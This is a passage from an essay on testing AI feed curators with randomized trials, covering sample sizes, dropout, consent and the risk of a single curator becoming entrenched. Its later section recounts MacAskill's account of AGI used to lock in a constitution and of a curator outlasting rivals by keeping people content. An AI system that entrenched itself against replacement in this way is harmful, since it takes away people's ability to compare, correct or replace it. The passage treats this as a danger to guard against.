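A difference in approval shows that approval depends on the curator, but it doesn't show which curator's users are right. The rival curators may have talked five people in a hundred out of good lives. To learn more, the researchers could record a simple measure of how people's lives are going before the trial, such as whether they are lonely. Suppose one resident in five is lonely.

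| Residents | Usual menu | Rival menu, first possible result | Rival menu, second possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 86% approve | 65% | 81% |
| Not lonely | 91% approve | 90% | 86% |
| Everyone | 90% approve | 85% | 85% |

Approval falls by five points in both results. In the first, nearly all of the fall comes from lonely people, which suggests that the rival menu helped people with worse lives notice that they might do better. In the second, the menu lowered approval equally among lonely people and everyone else, and approval is no better a guide to who is lonely than it was before. With 680 people in each group, the researchers could easily tell these results apart. Loneliness is a crude sign of a bad life, though, because people who are content with a solitary life would wrongly count against the town.

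If the two groups get the same result, the usual curator hasn't necessarily passed, because the margin of error would still be about three points either way and opposite effects on different people may have cancelled out.

A slant that every curator shares would not show up. If all six curators rely on uploaded film, all six will leave out the religious order, and approval could still be 90% in every group. Six curators built on similar language models might share subtler gaps. Including a menu that researchers assembled by visiting places that post nothing online would help with the omission of the order, but not with attitudes that everyone had already picked up from years of similar feeds.

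A year is also too short for many of the effects that matter, but a longer trial would lose people. If 5% dropped out each year, the researchers would need about 1,140 recruits per group to have 680 left after ten years. The people most affected by the trial would be especially likely to drop out, since anyone whom the rival menu led into the religious order would give up her phone and stop answering questionnaires.

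Neighbours also talk, so a woman with the usual feed may hear about the theatre from a woman with the other one. Assigning whole towns to a curator would reduce this, but it would require more participants. If researchers questioned 50 people in each town, and people in the same town gave even slightly similar answers, the study might need twice as many, or about 27 towns for each curator.

The trial might also change the course of people's lives. A woman could join the order, or decide against having children, because a computer put her in one group and not the other. Companies already run such experiments on their users, often without telling them, and Helberger and colleagues observe that a Facebook experiment provoked objections because people resent influence on their choices even when the reasons for it are good. Researchers would need consent, and participants would have to be free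 to look elsewhere and to leave. Researchers could also restrict the trial to menus that some curator already offers, so that nobody got a worse menu than she might have had anyway. Some choices would still be irreversible, so a participant who was about to take vows could be offered the other group's menu first. That would be the decent thing to do, though it would make the data slightly less reliable.

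### A curator that lasts

The trial needs at least two curators, and a society with only one might not be able to get a second later. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how that might happen, as part of MacAskill's argument that decisions made this century could shape the very distant future.

Institutions have usually changed in part because the people who ran them died and their successors thought differently. MacAskill describes how rulers with AGI, meaning AI able to do roughly any intellectual work that people can, might prevent this. They could give a system the goal of enforcing a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions hadn't drifted. If an AI curator preserved this way misjudged communes at the start, it would still misjudge them 300 years later.

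A curator could last a long time without being that secure at the start. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" is the point at which a government can use each period in power to secure a longer one, perhaps 10 years, then 20, then 40. Suppose a curator has a 90% chance of surviving each period. If every period lasts 10 years, it has to survive 15 of them to last 150 years, and its chance of doing so is about 21%. If each period is twice as long as the one before, it has to survive only four, and the chance is about 66%. A curator could lengthen its periods just by leaving people content with it.

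People might also not object to a single curator because they are content. MacAskill expects the population of a dictatorship with AGI to endorse it, because the rulers will have been able to design people who do. Selecting what people see is a weaker tool than designing them, but a single curator could use it for generations, and people would not see a competitor's users living differently. MacAskill names competition between companies, countries and ideologies as one of the things that have kept societies changing.

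Mistakes are easier to find and correct when there are many curators. If one feed hides the theatre and another doesn't, people will notice that the actors all seem to come from the second feed's users, and those who want to can switch. This fails if the curators all have the same owner or the same interest. It also fails if people can't switch, because each curator is then a small monopoly with the unchecked power that Pettit calls domination.

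Someone with an excellent curator might still want to make it permanent. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving values open may seem reckless to anyone who fears that fascists will one day replace those values with their own. But supporters of a bad curator would feel just as sure, and without a rival to compare, neither group could find out whether its curator was good or bad. If the favourite really was the best, keeping several curators would do some harm, but much less than keeping only the worst.

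In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless someone renews them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began in the 1960s under agreements that its members were to renegotiate after five years. Making the agreements temporary helped bring other countries into the project alongside the United States.

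Giving a curator an expiry date might achieve very little on its own, because the people voting on its renewal would have seen the world through its selection. Ana and her neighbours would probably renew it by a large majority. The vote would be more informative if some of them, chosen at random, had spent the previous two years with rival curators, and if everyone could see, before voting, how those people's answers differed. For the rivals to exist by then, someone would have to pay for them through the 17 years in which almost nobody wanted to use them.
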